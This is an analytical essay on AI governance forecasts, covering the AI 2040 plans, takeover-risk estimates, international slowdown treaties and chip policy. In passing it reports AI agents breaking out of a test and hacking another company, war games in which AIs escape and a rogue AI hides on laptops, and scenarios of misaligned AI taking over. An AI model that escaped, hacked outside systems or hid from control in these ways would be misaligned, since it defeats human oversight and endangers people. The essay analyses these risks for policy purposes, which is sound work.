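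The calculation can be turned into a test. Suppose a year of someone's work could either move *m* percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, or cut the risk within Plan D by *k* points. Politics wins if:

0.38 × *m* > *d* × *k*

If the chance of Plan D (*d*) is 50%, advocacy is the better choice only if it moves more than 1.3 points of probability for each point by which research would cut the risk. Two people who agree on every number in Greenblatt's table could still choose different careers, because one expects advocacy to move very little probability (*m*) and the other expects research to cut very little risk (*k*).

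There is some evidence about *m*, though none of it measures the chance of a treaty. Encouragingly, a single campaigner from the advocacy group ControlAI brought together Canadian members of parliament from several parties, who signed a public statement and prompted a series of hearings on superintelligence. Officials who have never heard an argument may also be easier to influence than those who have heard and rejected it. But a study of long doorstep conversations, which are among the most effective known methods of persuasion, found that ten minutes shifted attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. The commenter also cites this study, and concludes that advocates have to return repeatedly and that officials need to hear the same message from independent people.

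The commenter concedes that Anthropic's Mythos model, and the meeting it led to between Anthropic and the White House, may have raised political awareness of cyberattacks more than all the advocacy groups combined. But the officials the commenter met with thought only about cyberattacks, and some asked whether the alarm was hype. A capability can frighten a government without bringing it closer to Plan A if nobody has explained how that capability connects to loss of control.

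A shortage of advocates doesn't by itself show that more of them would succeed. The field might be small because early efforts achieved little, and getting a parliamentary hearing in Ottawa is much easier than getting inspectors into Chinese datacenters. Time is also short, since Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. A researcher who finishes a cheap technique next year can give it to a company's safety team immediately, while an advocate who persuades an official next year has only begun. But if a crisis comes, governments will probably turn to people they already know.

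Critics of advocacy also worry that it could do harm, which would make *m* negative. The policy analyst Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously, but he expects hasty rules to lock in mistakes and doubts the US government's competence. Richard Ngo has warned that raising awareness without concrete proposals can intensify the race, since some people who come to believe in powerful AI found companies to build it. The commenter replies that advocates now have specific requests ready, and that if the chance of takeover is near 50%, inaction is more dangerous. The second reply does depend on the probabilities, so someone who put Plan D's risk at 5% could reasonably side with Ball.

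Others expect governments to become willing to act on their own as AI improves, and think they will then lack a working way to verify an agreement. If so, engineers who build verification devices now would do more for Plan A than lobbyists would. The commenter doubts that political will would rise fast enough on its own and thinks basic verification is already good enough to start with.

The two positions overlap. A company that moves from Plan D to Plan C has itself gained political will, so Greenblatt's emphasis on leadership includes a kind of persuasion. The commenter says advocates needn't move straight from D to A because each step helps. Greenblatt and the commenter differ mostly over whose minds to change and how soon a government could act.

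### How his figures changed in 2026

As a co-author of *AI 2040*, Greenblatt gave a new estimate of 28% for the chance that Plan D happens. Hamamoto reports that he gave a 55% chance of avoiding takeover if it does, which leaves a 45% risk of takeover, the same as in 2025. *AI 2040* also defines Plan D similarly. It counts a near-full-speed race as Plan D if developers spend at least 1% of their resources on safety, and as Plan E if they spend less.

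Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk under Plan A later rose from 7% to 19%. The authors' individual estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover under the newer plan ranged from 70% to 81%, and his was the highest. The increase may reflect differences between the plans rather than a change of mind about the same event. The earlier plan had about ten years of slowdown, whereas Lifland estimates about six for the newer one, measured differently. The 2025 figure of 7% also seems to assume that governments carry out the plan almost perfectly.

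Hamamoto reports no explanation from Greenblatt for the higher number. Greenblatt spends part of a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on a concrete takeover scenario, but the interview's chapter headings don't mention coordination plans.

Kokotajlo's estimates suggest how much the quality of an agreement matters. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A, but the individual estimates for *AI 2040* were 19% or more for takeover alone. If total catastrophe includes takeover, it should be at least as likely. The most likely explanation is that he had a better-run version of the plan in mind in the interview.

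The new Plan A would require developers to publish almost all of their research, which readers of the announcement said might add risk. One objected that others could use newly published techniques to upgrade models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) anyone can already download. Another pointed out that nobody can make published research secret again. The abstract of Greenblatt's 2025 post does not mention a publication requirement. These objections might justify a higher figure, but nothing indicates that they were his reasons.

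From the 2026 figures, the overall risk Greenblatt was implying should be between about 26% and 55%. Plan D contributes 0.28 × 0.45, or 12.6 points. If none of the other plans is safer than his Plan A, the remaining 72% of probability adds at least 0.72 × 0.19, or 13.7 points, which gives the lower figure. The upper figure uses the lowest probability that any of the five authors gave to Plans A, B, C+ and C (3%, 8%, 8% and 10%), puts the remaining 43% on Plan E at its 2025 risk of 75%, and assumes that Plans B and C+ are no riskier than Plan D. The implied risk is probably well below 55%, because the 43% also has to cover a complete halt and everything else the authors called "Other".

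The new figures also change the comparison between plans. Greenblatt put the takeover risk under *AI 2040*'s Plan C at about 20%. Kokotajlo put it at about 70%, and put the risk under Plan D at 90%. The table shows how many percentage points the overall risk falls when ten points of probability move away from Plan D. Kokotajlo's figure for Plan A is somewhere within the range *AI 2040* gives, so his entry is also a range.

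| Probability moves from D to | Greenblatt, 2025 | Greenblatt, 2026 | Kokotajlo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3.8 | 2.6 | 6.0 to 7.1 |
| Plan C | Presumably less than 3.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

By Greenblatt's 2026 numbers, a cautious leader (Plan C) removes almost as much takeover risk as an international agreement (Plan A). The two figures come from different parts of *AI 2040*, so the tenth of a point between them means little. But they clearly favour Plan C if company leaders are easier to persuade than two rival governments. The figures leave out the risk of war or dictatorship, which Plan A is also meant to reduce.

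For Kokotajlo, an agreement is worth at least three times as much as a cautious leader, because he doesn't believe a few months are enough to fix a misaligned system. Someone with his numbers would have reason to work on an agreement even if it were much harder to get than a cautious leader. The difference between these two co-authors over where to work depends on their risk estimates as well as on tractability, unlike the difference between Greenblatt and the commenter.

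## How likely is an internationally enforced slowdown?

Kokotajlo and his *AI 2040* co-authors put the chance of an enforced slowdown agreed between states at 5 to 20%. In early August 2026, an interviewer gave Kokotajlo's own estimate as 18%, up from 15%. The team recommends such a deal but does not predict it. In its announcement, the AI Futures Project calls the deal "plausible enough to aim for". Scott Alexander calls the scenario a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

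### What the United States and China would have to agree

In the scenario, AI is the main issue of the 2028 presidential election, and the winner makes a deal with China the following year. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments forbid companies to let AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves at full speed. Kokotajlo considers this ban the most important part of the plan.

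Kokotajlo ranks research transparency second. Under the plan he described on Scaling Laws, a podcast from Lawfare and the University of Texas School of Law, datacenters that serve customers would stay as private as they are now, but engineers would limit the bandwidth between their chips so that nobody could train a large model there efficiently. Training would move to new datacenters, where inspectors from the United States, China and perhaps Singapore or Switzerland would work on site and the owners would publish a running log of what the machines do. Companies would have to reveal their methods but not their models' weights, so a terrorist couldn't download a model and remove its safety training.

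Publication would also let companies in other countries catch up, which the team wants because it fears a monopoly on advanced AI. Kokotajlo prefers publication to monthly visits from government auditors, who might miss something or be fooled. Rival companies would also read the logs and would have strong reason to report a dangerous experiment.

The governments must also be able to undo the growth in computing power if the deal fails. Besides placing datacenters abroad, the plan gives each side a kill switch for the other's chips. American chips stop working unless they keep receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips need one from the United States.

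The slowdown is slow only compared with a race. New training stops for about six months in 2029 while engineers convert the old datacenters, then resumes cautiously until a second pause in the 2030s, when AI systems match top professionals in nearly every field. By then the economy is roughly doubling every year, and by 2036 only 8% of Americans have jobs. If researchers still can't align stronger systems, the second pause can last indefinitely.

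Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that inspectors could verify a halt today by visiting each datacenter and checking that the chips are cold. This would be very costly because nobody could use the chips while they were shut off. Developing and making the first devices that let datacenters serve customers but block training might cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring might add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new datacenter. If those estimates are right, money and technology are not the main reasons the odds of an enforced slowdown are low.

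"Enforced" has a limited meaning here. Suppose a Chinese company starts work on systems that learn continuously on the job, and American experts think the method would defeat current safety techniques, but the Chinese regulator disagrees. The United States can then complain, impose tariffs or, in Kokotajlo's example, leave China out of the next Olympics. If the United States is frightened enough, it can destroy the new Chinese datacenters and expect to lose its own in return.

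### What counts as "something like it"

The 5 to 20% range covers Plan A "or something like it", which may be why its lower end is above the 3% that one author gave Plan A itself. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that any major deal with China seems unlikely, and so does any rule that makes companies go much slower than they could. He thought total research transparency was probably the least likely part of the plan. Some of his co-authors think it would be nice to have but that ordinary audits would probably be enough. A treaty with confidential audits might therefore count as "something like" Plan A, and it would be easier to get.

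The pace is also flexible. A review of the plan on the blog Bayesian Investor argues that the rate of AI progress should change as evidence emerges about how hard alignment is. A deal could then end well before 2040, or long after, and still follow the plan's logic, though it is less clear whether a deal that collapsed after a year would count. The scenario has also changed since July. Timewell (2026), a company column about it, notes corrections and updates as late as 23 September, so figures quoted from the site may come from different versions.

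The deadline matters more for Kokotajlo than for Thomas Larsen, the lead author. Larsen's median date for superintelligence is 2030, so the scenario describes a fairly typical future for him. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028, before the scenario's deal begins. If a deal could come only after 2028, and only if AI research was not yet automated by then (a 50% chance, given his median), an overall 18% chance of a deal would require a 36% chance in those futures. He may think some deals could come earlier than in the scenario, or during an emergency.

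Even under Plan A, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe. Combined with his 18% chance that governments make the deal, this gives about a 15% chance that they make it and avoid total catastrophe (0.18 × 0.85). The same calculation gives about 4 to 17% for the team's range. Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake, most likely in the first years, when they have the least experience. His next worry is that the deal will break down, for example because of a war over Taiwan.

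### Kokotajlo's revision after the Hugging Face incident

When Kevin Frazier, the host of Scaling Laws, interviewed Kokotajlo on 3 August, he said that Kokotajlo had changed his estimates for Plans A and D after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. Kokotajlo answered Frazier's next question, about feedback on the scenario, without disputing or explaining the figures.

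The size of the change is easier to judge in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Given new evidence, a forecaster who follows the rules of probability multiplies the old odds by the chance of seeing that evidence if the event will happen, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event won't.

| Outcome | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
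| Plan A | 15% | 18% | 1.24 |
| Plan D | 30% | 20% | 0.58 |
| Everything else | 55% | 62% | 1.34 |

The first two rows come from Frazier, and the others are calculated from them. If the incident was the only reason for the change, Kokotajlo considered it about 1.2 times as likely in a world heading for an international deal as in other worlds. That makes it weak evidence for Plan A and stronger evidence against Plan D, by a factor of about 1.7. Plan D's probability fell by ten percentage points and Plan A's rose by three. The other seven points went to futures in which somebody slows down without this kind of deal, or to outcomes outside the named plans.

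The effect on his overall estimate of takeover risk is modest. Given his estimates of the risk under each plan, moving three percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the total by about two points. If the other seven points all went to Plan C, the total would fall by another 1.4 points.

A rogue AI incident could make a treaty more likely by changing how seriously Chinese leaders take loss of control. A week before the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they probably don't take it very seriously but might start to if they see enough examples like this one. He didn't give this as the reason for raising his estimate by three points. His median date for automated AI research was 2030 in late 2025 but had since returned to 2028, which leaves less time to negotiate. If his estimates are consistent, something else must have outweighed that.

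### Would both governments want a deal?

A deal needs two willing governments and terms they can settle before it is too late:

P(deal) = P(US willing) × P(China willing | US willing) × P(terms agreed in time | both willing)

With invented values of 40%, 60% and 60%, the chance of a deal is about 14%. Raising the first to 50% increases the chance to 18%, so a modest change in Washington alone could account for a revision as large as Kokotajlo's. If a scare also raised China's willingness to 70%, the chance would be 21%.

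Kokotajlo thinks even an American official who doesn't believe AI could escape control has reasons to want a deal. Whoever controls the first superintelligence might be able to rule the country, and neither the president nor the head of an AI company can be sure of being that person. Other countries might also attack before the United States gets that far ahead. He admits that a president or chief executive who expects to gain control might still be tempted to race. Those people would also have the most say over an agreement, so there may be no deal even if everyone else wants one.

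Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably believe that waiting favors them, which gives them little reason to make a deal. They might change their minds if they came to fear losing control of AI, or if they saw that American computing power would keep them behind until superintelligence arrived. Asked which country was less likely to want a deal, he said probably the United States, because it is ahead, though he had no strong opinion. A bigger American lead would give China more reason to negotiate and the United States less.

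Smuggled chips could spoil a deal that both sides wanted. Even honest Chinese officials can't prove that none of China's chips are in a secret project if they don't know where all the chips are. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce US export controls properly or repeal them. He thinks the controls have probably made cooperation less likely so far.

He tells people who call the idea unrealistic that politics can change very fast. His wartime example, in which the United States and the Soviet Union became allies only after Hitler invaded the USSR, also shows how quickly rivals can cooperate against a threat both can see. But that took an invasion, and a danger from AI might not be so obvious until it was too late.

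The team has some evidence from about 100 war games it has run, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most begin a few months before AI systems automate AI research. In a fair number, though not most, the United States and China suddenly agree to shut down their datacenters, often after an AI has escaped, but by then it is usually too late. Three or four games ended with an international shutdown in force, a small secret project still running in one or both countries, and a rogue AI hiding on people's laptops.

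About ten other games began with an informal agreement between the US and China on something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but in roughly two of them, as Kokotajlo remembers it, misaligned AI took over after a new administration abandoned the limits. That rate is close to his 15% estimate of catastrophe, though a sample this small would also fit a true rate of 5% or 40%. The games are weaker evidence about whether a deal will happen, because the players know the team's concerns, a session covers a year in six or seven turns, and the players don't need Senate approval for a treaty.

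### Could a deal be enforced?

Doubts about enforcement make governments less likely to sign a deal, and make any deal they do sign more likely to collapse.

One doubt is that China might sign and cheat. The team estimates that about 99% of the world's useful AI computing power is in large datacenters that owners could declare, and it worked out what China could do with the other 1% in a secret facility under a hydroelectric power station. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times less computing power might make AI research about three times slower, which implies that a hundred times less would make it roughly ten times slower. If the open projects needed one year to reach superintelligence, the hidden one would need about ten. Copying what the open projects publish could speed it up, so the real gap would be smaller.

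Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a hidden project could succeed in two years should be even more worried about a race. A small project could only move that fast with very efficient methods, and a large company using the same methods would need only a few months. So the assumption that makes a treaty hard to police also makes going without one more dangerous. This is a reason to want a treaty, but it doesn't make one more likely.

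A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would gain from cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would still have slowed the Americans. The scenario puts the chance that such a project wins at less than 10%, and the reader thought it was much higher. That is the chance of success, though, and China might well try even at those odds. The reader's argument also gives China a reason to sign and the United States a reason not to. Kokotajlo replies to the second point that China would slow down too, and that the United States would keep its lead in computing power throughout.

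Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has a different worry, which he calls "dry tinder". Companies would keep building datacenters during the slowdown. By Kokotajlo's rule, 100 times more computing power would make research about ten times faster, so if the deal then broke down, a year-long race could end in about five weeks. Destroying the new chips is meant to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that a government would do it, since retaliation would wreck its own economy. Nuclear deterrence is more credible because a country under nuclear attack has already lost far more.

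Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He wants destruction to cause such heavy losses that nobody threatens it over a trade dispute, and he concedes that other countries might not dare to stop an American company that had a fairly convincing safety case. He still prefers that situation to the present one, since researchers would have had several extra years to work on alignment. But a government has to decide whether to sign before it gets any of those years, and an official who expects the other side to call their bluff has a reason to refuse.

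Davidson would rather ban new datacenters and let companies improve their algorithms. One of the Lightcone staff who worked on *AI 2040* favours a similar variant and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many futures. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's version reasonable and says he would be very happy with it. He prefers his own because governments can destroy chips but can't uninvent algorithms, and because he suspects that new methods cause more misalignment than larger models do. Extra chips would also make it easier to use safety techniques that need ten times as much computing power. These differences matter for the forecast because several quite different treaties could count as success, so negotiators who can't agree on one can try another.

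Published algorithms could also undermine a deal by making large datacenters unnecessary. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one LessWrong user argued that researchers who publish freely will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The user wanted to restrict who may learn about new methods, much as the United States restricts knowledge of military radar. Another pointed out that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and a third guessed that about 90% of such progress needs a lot of computing power anyway.

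If publication were restricted, inspectors from both countries might know of an extremely efficient method that nobody else had. Either government could then run it secretly without the other being able to tell. The deal would depend on both governments fearing misaligned AI enough not to use the method even if their rival might, whereas signing the deal would require far less fear. The plan's proponents added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether a system is safe, but they were open to stricter limits on publication if the political will appeared.

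### The chances of a complete halt

Plan S would avoid some of these problems by stopping frontier development altogether. The most detailed proposal of this kind is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt all work that advances general AI capabilities, but people could keep using existing AI applications. Members would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research. MIRI's *Summary* describes a treaty of fifteen articles and sketches a possible path to adoption.

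The halt would last until AI development can proceed safely. When MIRI released the report, it wrote that this "could mean decades" because researchers understand large neural networks so poorly. Six months earlier, Barnett and Scher, two of the report's four lead authors, had seen no political will for a halt, so they were proposing a treaty before governments were ready to agree to one.

The 5 to 20% estimate covers only Plan A, and the team counts a complete halt separately. The chance of an international slowdown of either kind could be noticeably higher, since a frightened public may ask for a ban before it asks for a carefully supervised expansion. Kokotajlo expects large parts of the public to favour shutting AI down. But public support for a ban might instead raise Plan A's chances by making a partial deal look like a compromise.

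Kokotajlo's main objection to a halt is that it would sooner or later collapse. He also thinks it would make any secret project more dangerous, because the open projects would no longer be moving ahead of it, and that countries would have a reason to leave, because they would be giving up most of the benefits of human-level AI. People who prefer a halt answer that he underestimates what governments can agree on. He says he might change sides if he became convinced that such agreements could last for decades. In the LessWrong discussion, the team said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

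How long a halt has to last depends on what people would do with the time. One LessWrong user, who thinks alignment may be far too hard for present researchers, wanted to use a halt to make humans more intelligent. Someone replied that raising the intelligence of the whole population enough to matter would be almost impossible within 30 years, and unlikely even within 60. A halt for that purpose would have to last through at least seven or eight US presidential elections. A person could think a halt has a reasonable chance of being signed and still think it very unlikely to last that long.

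### What the events of 2026 add

Kokotajlo has called several events of 2026 encouraging, though only some concern China. He was impressed that the Trump administration went from rejecting AI regulation to ordering Anthropic to stop deploying a version of its model Claude because users might get around its safeguards. He takes this as proof that a government can reverse itself quickly once it is worried. He also told 80,000 Hours that governance now looks better than he expected a year or two ago, and alignment somewhat worse. His more hopeful view of governance is consistent with his higher figure for Plan A, though he didn't put a number on it.

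The order concerned one American company, which had to obey American law. A treaty would require the same administration to accept Chinese inspectors in American datacenters. An administration willing to restrain its own companies has taken one necessary step, and Kokotajlo thinks China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already restricted itself. But an administration can also restrict a model because it fears China will misuse or copy it, and that motive makes a shared slowdown harder.

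About 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* after *AI 2040* came out. They said that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other governments. OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare he found this "very encouraging". He said that until recently the companies had in effect been planning to follow Plan D.

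He drew that conclusion about Plan D, and didn't connect the letter to the three extra points for Plan A. That is reasonable, because employees can slow their own company or make it harder for managers to ignore the risks, while Chinese leaders have no particular reason to listen to them. The letter also asks for the ability to slow down, which a government could acquire and never use. But the letter does remove one argument against a treaty, since officials in Washington can no longer assume that the whole industry would fight it.

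In September 2026, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, with the next exchange due by November. Kokotajlo's 18% estimate predates the summit by about seven weeks, so it can't reflect what the leaders agreed. Planners who had expected no official contact on superintelligence should probably raise their odds of a deal a little, but those who already took such contact into account when they estimated 5% or 20% have less reason to change their figure.

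An incident channel lets one government tell another that something has gone wrong, but only after the event, and each side decides what to report. Under Plan A, Chinese inspectors would see a dangerous training run in an American datacenter while it was happening, and the two governments would already have agreed to forbid such runs. A government that reports nothing through an incident channel faces no penalty. Because the channel comes with no limits on what companies may train and no count of anyone's chips, both countries could use it faithfully and still race at full speed.

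In the formula above, the channel and the dialogue mostly affect the last term, the chance that two willing governments agree on terms in time. They could be a starting point for the constant contact between officials that Kokotajlo imagines. The officials would also need practice in deciding which incidents are serious, because under Plan A they would argue about that all the time. If an AI system escaped in 2027, a working channel might give governments extra weeks to negotiate, which they usually lacked in the war games.

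The November exchange could provide better evidence than the announcement did. If the two sides began discussing how to count each other's chips, or agreed to test monitoring devices in a single datacenter, they would be working on the part of Plan A that takes longest to set up. An agreement only to keep talking would barely change the chance of an enforced slowdown.

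## How likely is the United States to slow down without an international agreement?

Going by the published odds, a slowdown by the United States alone is at least as plausible as a deal with China. Each of the five *AI 2040* authors who gave odds put at least 8% on Plan C+, in which the government regulates American AI companies, and at least 8% on Plan B, in which it also sabotages Chinese AI. If both plans count as slowing down without an agreement, every author gave that outcome at least 16%. In August 2026 Kokotajlo had 18% on Plan A and 20% on Plan D, and none of the five put Plan C below 10%, which leaves him at most about 52% for Plans B and C+ together. The true figure could be anywhere in between, and much depends on how far ahead of China the United States is when it tries.

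### How the lead limits the slowdown

In a national slowdown the government restrains companies in its own territory while Chinese companies carry on. Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead and its companies then run at a fraction *v* of full speed. China gains 1 − *v* months of progress on them every month, so the lead lasts *L* / (1 − *v*) months. In that time the American companies fall behind their full-speed schedule by:

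delay = (1 − *v*) × *L* / (1 − *v*) = *L*

Without an agreement, the United States can delay AI development by no more than its lead before rivals catch up, whether it pauses completely or slows down. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that American companies were something like six months ahead. A complete pause would use up that lead in six months. At half speed the lead would last a year, but the companies would make six months of progress in that time, so the delay would again be six months. To stay ahead, the government would have to end the slowdown sooner, which is why Kokotajlo speaks of a slowdown of "a few months".

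In early August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argued for saving most of any delay until late in the automation of AI research, when mistakes are more dangerous and the systems are capable enough to help with alignment. But a government that saves its lead for later could lose months of it at once if Chinese spies steal the best American model.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's team published in April 2025, the leading Chinese company is about six months behind the leading American one in mid-2026, and China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. In February 2027, Chinese agents steal the American company's newest model. The White House has just added security requirements to the company's contract, but too late to prevent the theft. China still has far fewer chips, so the United States keeps some advantage, but a slowdown that relied on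 a six-month lead would no longer be safe.

A six-month lead is also too short for the national tier, which needs one to three years. Marsh writes in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a 2025 guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, that Plan B needs a lead of at least a year. To get that, the government would have to double the current US lead or slow China down. Kokotajlo describes ways to slow China that range from strictly enforced export controls to cyberattacks and military strikes. If such measures halved the speed of Chinese progress, a six-month lead would allow a one-year pause. The measures would also give China reason to retaliate.

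### From *AI 2027* to Plan B

*AI 2027* has two endings, which split when researchers find evidence that their newest system is misaligned. In the race ending, the company keeps using the system, and AI eventually kills humanity. In the slowdown ending, a committee of company leaders and government officials restricts the system, and researchers replace it with models whose reasoning they can read. The president moves computing power from the other American companies to the leading one so that it can slow down without losing to China. The two countries make a deal only later. Humans survive, but a handful of people hold enormous power. 80,000 Hours describes the scenario's outcomes as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

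Kokotajlo has described *AI 2027* as his team's best guess, at each point, of what was most likely to happen next. The team wrote the race ending this way, then returned to the point where the two endings split and wrote the slowdown ending as the route most likely to leave humans in control. This implies that they considered the slowdown less likely than the race, but it doesn't show whether they gave it a 5% or a 40% chance.

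Marsh wrote in a post later that year that Plans C and D seemed most likely to him and Plan A least likely, which puts Plan B in between. He wrote that most of the AI Futures Project's staff tentatively agreed with his post. By August 2026, however, Kokotajlo thought Plan A was nearly as likely as Plan D. Plan B's current odds are harder to tell, because the host of the Lawfare interview gave only the figures for A and D. Plan D lost seven more points than Plan A gained. If all seven went to Plans B and C+, the national tier gained more than the international one.

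Plan B requires US officials who fear misaligned AI enough to hold back their own companies but distrust China too much to accept inspectors. In *AI 2040*'s short scenarios for Plans B and C, talks fail over inspections. Officials with these fears might equally decide to let inspectors in, or might care so much about winning that they never use the US lead to slow down. But a president can start Plan B without any foreign government's consent, so it is easier to begin than Plan A, though not necessarily easier to finish.

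Marsh worries about how Plan B would end. The United States could build an overwhelming advantage and impose its will on everyone else, or hand control to its AI systems early and hope they are aligned. China might anticipate either and escalate towards war. The two governments could also make a deal late, after years of hostile chip production had made it harder to verify. A president who saw these prospects clearly would have reason to try for a deal first, which makes Plan B somewhat less likely and Plan A more likely.

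Even a well-run slowdown within the American lead might leave a great deal of risk. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which AI systems need 1.5 years at full speed to get from automating all coding to outperforming top experts in almost everything. At that speed, the chance of takeover is 75%. Regulators who keep the country ahead of China reduce it to about 40% by allowing each of three companies a risk of roughly 1% a month. This is consistent with the total of about 42% that three companies would reach by running that risk for 18 months. The numbers are illustrative, and the AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about the real ones.

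### Regulate at home, then invite China

Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in *AI 2040* before the deal with China. The researcher Richard Ngo had criticised the scenario for accepting Washington's view of AI as a race in which no country can regulate until its rival does. Kokotajlo partly agrees, and told 80,000 Hours the scenario was "too DC-brained". Large parts of the American public want AI regulated whatever other countries do, so he thinks domestic rules would be easier to pass than a treaty and would make a later offer to China more credible.

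Kokotajlo answers the objection that China would catch up by arguing that much of its progress comes from American companies, so it would have less to draw on if they slowed down. Some of their ideas are public. For example, everyone could see Anthropic invest successfully in AI that writes code. Other ideas leak, and he assumes that Chinese intelligence has thoroughly penetrated the American companies. Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

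This changes the calculation. Suppose Chinese progress slows by a fraction *f* of any American slowdown. China then closes the gap at a rate of (1 − *v*)(1 − *f*), and the total delay becomes:

delay = *L* / (1 − *f*)

If *f* is zero, a six-month lead provides six months, as before. If *f* is one half, it provides a year, the minimum for the national tier. For three years, *f* would have to be five-sixths. Kokotajlo doesn't give a figure for *f*, but he says China might catch up "a little bit" and that he hasn't thought the proposal through in great detail.

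Kokotajlo suggests that the government require AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. He estimates that they now spend perhaps half on research and training, and guesses that the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50%. This agrees with his other estimate that research goes about three times slower with a tenth of the computing power. By that estimate, cutting research from 50% to 20% of computing power, a 2.5-fold reduction, would slow progress by about 35%.

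The AI Futures Project has a stricter version. Companies would use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that they must publish. That would leave 5% for making models more capable, and the team assumes the safety work would improve capabilities about as much as another 5% would. The table applies Kokotajlo's rule of thumb to both proposals and to a complete pause, starting from a six-month lead.

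| Rule for US companies | US speed | Lead lasts if China doesn't slow | Lead lasts if China slows half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | 0% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | About 46% | 11 months | 22 months |
| 80% for customers | About 65% | 17 months | 34 months |

The total delay in all three rows is six months in the third column and twelve in the fourth. The milder rules last longer because they use up the lead more slowly. That could make them easier to pass, since the government would have more than a year to see how China responded. The AI Futures Project wants its risk limits to be tighter if China adopts similar rules and looser if China speeds up.

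*f* would probably change. As the gap narrowed, Chinese companies would have less left to copy and would depend more on their own research, which they do with fewer chips. But if the Chinese government saw the Americans holding back, it might put far more of its chips into research, which would lower *f*. Theft could also move *f* in either direction, because models that American companies had built but decided not to use could still be stolen, unlike models they hadn't built. A government with poor security should therefore slow down earlier than one with good security, even though late months are more valuable.

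A slowdown would be less politically difficult than a shutdown. Under the 80% rule, companies would have more computing power for customers, so AI services might get slightly cheaper. Kokotajlo adds that progress at half of today's speed would still be among the fastest technological changes in history. Another of the project's proposals would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. Someone who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept that rule because they would expect it to have little effect. The rule would have the largest effect where automated research would otherwise speed up AI progress the most.

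Writing for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues take the threat from China more seriously in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026). They warn that without an international agreement, rules on American companies could put those companies at a disadvantage. They would rather extend the American lead first, to gain time and bargaining power. In the formula, they want to raise *L* and don't count on *f*. They also aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, partly because a government might do it badly.

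Fist and colleagues also disagree with the AI Futures Project about how ready the government is. The project thinks Washington could order a slowdown today with essentially no preparation, while Fist and colleagues say the form they prefer would be impossible without groundwork. These claims are compatible because they concern different slowdowns. A government with enough legal power can order companies to stop training, and threats of heavy penalties and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to catch violators. The slowdown Fist and colleagues prefer would move resources away from only the riskiest research once a danger threshold is crossed, which requires officials who can recognise that research. Washington could order the cruder slowdown now, but it is the one companies and voters would resist most.

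### Chip exports

Chip policy affects the lead more directly than any other federal decision, and it has changed several times since 2025. In April 2025 the administration restricted sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, but it reversed that decision in July. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. If China buys many such chips, *L* shrinks and *f* probably falls, because companies with more chips depend less on American discoveries.

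Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028 that differ mainly in whether the United States keeps its lead. In one, the country has tightened its controls, obstructed distillation and stayed ahead. In the other, it has left the loopholes open and Chinese companies have caught up. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to be most promising in the first scenario. Anthropic isn't a neutral source, because it would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese rivals, but the basic point about the lead follows from the arithmetic.

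Tighter controls would not necessarily make a slowdown more likely. Marsh left them out of his main recommendations because opinions about them varied within the AI Futures Project. A larger lead would let the United States devote more resources to safety without falling behind, but it could also make the Americans less interested in an international deal. The first effect matters more for a slowdown by the United States alone, which requires no deal, though a president with a large lead might still be tempted to keep racing in order to win.

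Kokotajlo advised enforcing the export controls or repealing them, but he didn't cite the export decisions as a reason for changing his odds. A planner who did revise because of the H200 decision should lower the odds of a US slowdown without an agreement somewhat, and by more if China receives more chips.

US policy showed signs of changing in 2026. After Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials that spring, Platformer expected a push for tighter controls. David Sacks, who had argued for looser controls, had recently left his post as the White House's AI adviser for a seat on an advisory council.

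### Reviews, bills and a voluntary accord

The review of new models that the White House was considering in May 2026 would not have slowed anyone's research, but it might have helped to protect the lead. By opposing wider access to Mythos, officials also kept it from people who might distil it. They wanted to use the model themselves, and the National Security Agency was using it to search Microsoft's products for flaws. An administration that values a powerful model this highly may be reluctant to delay the next one.

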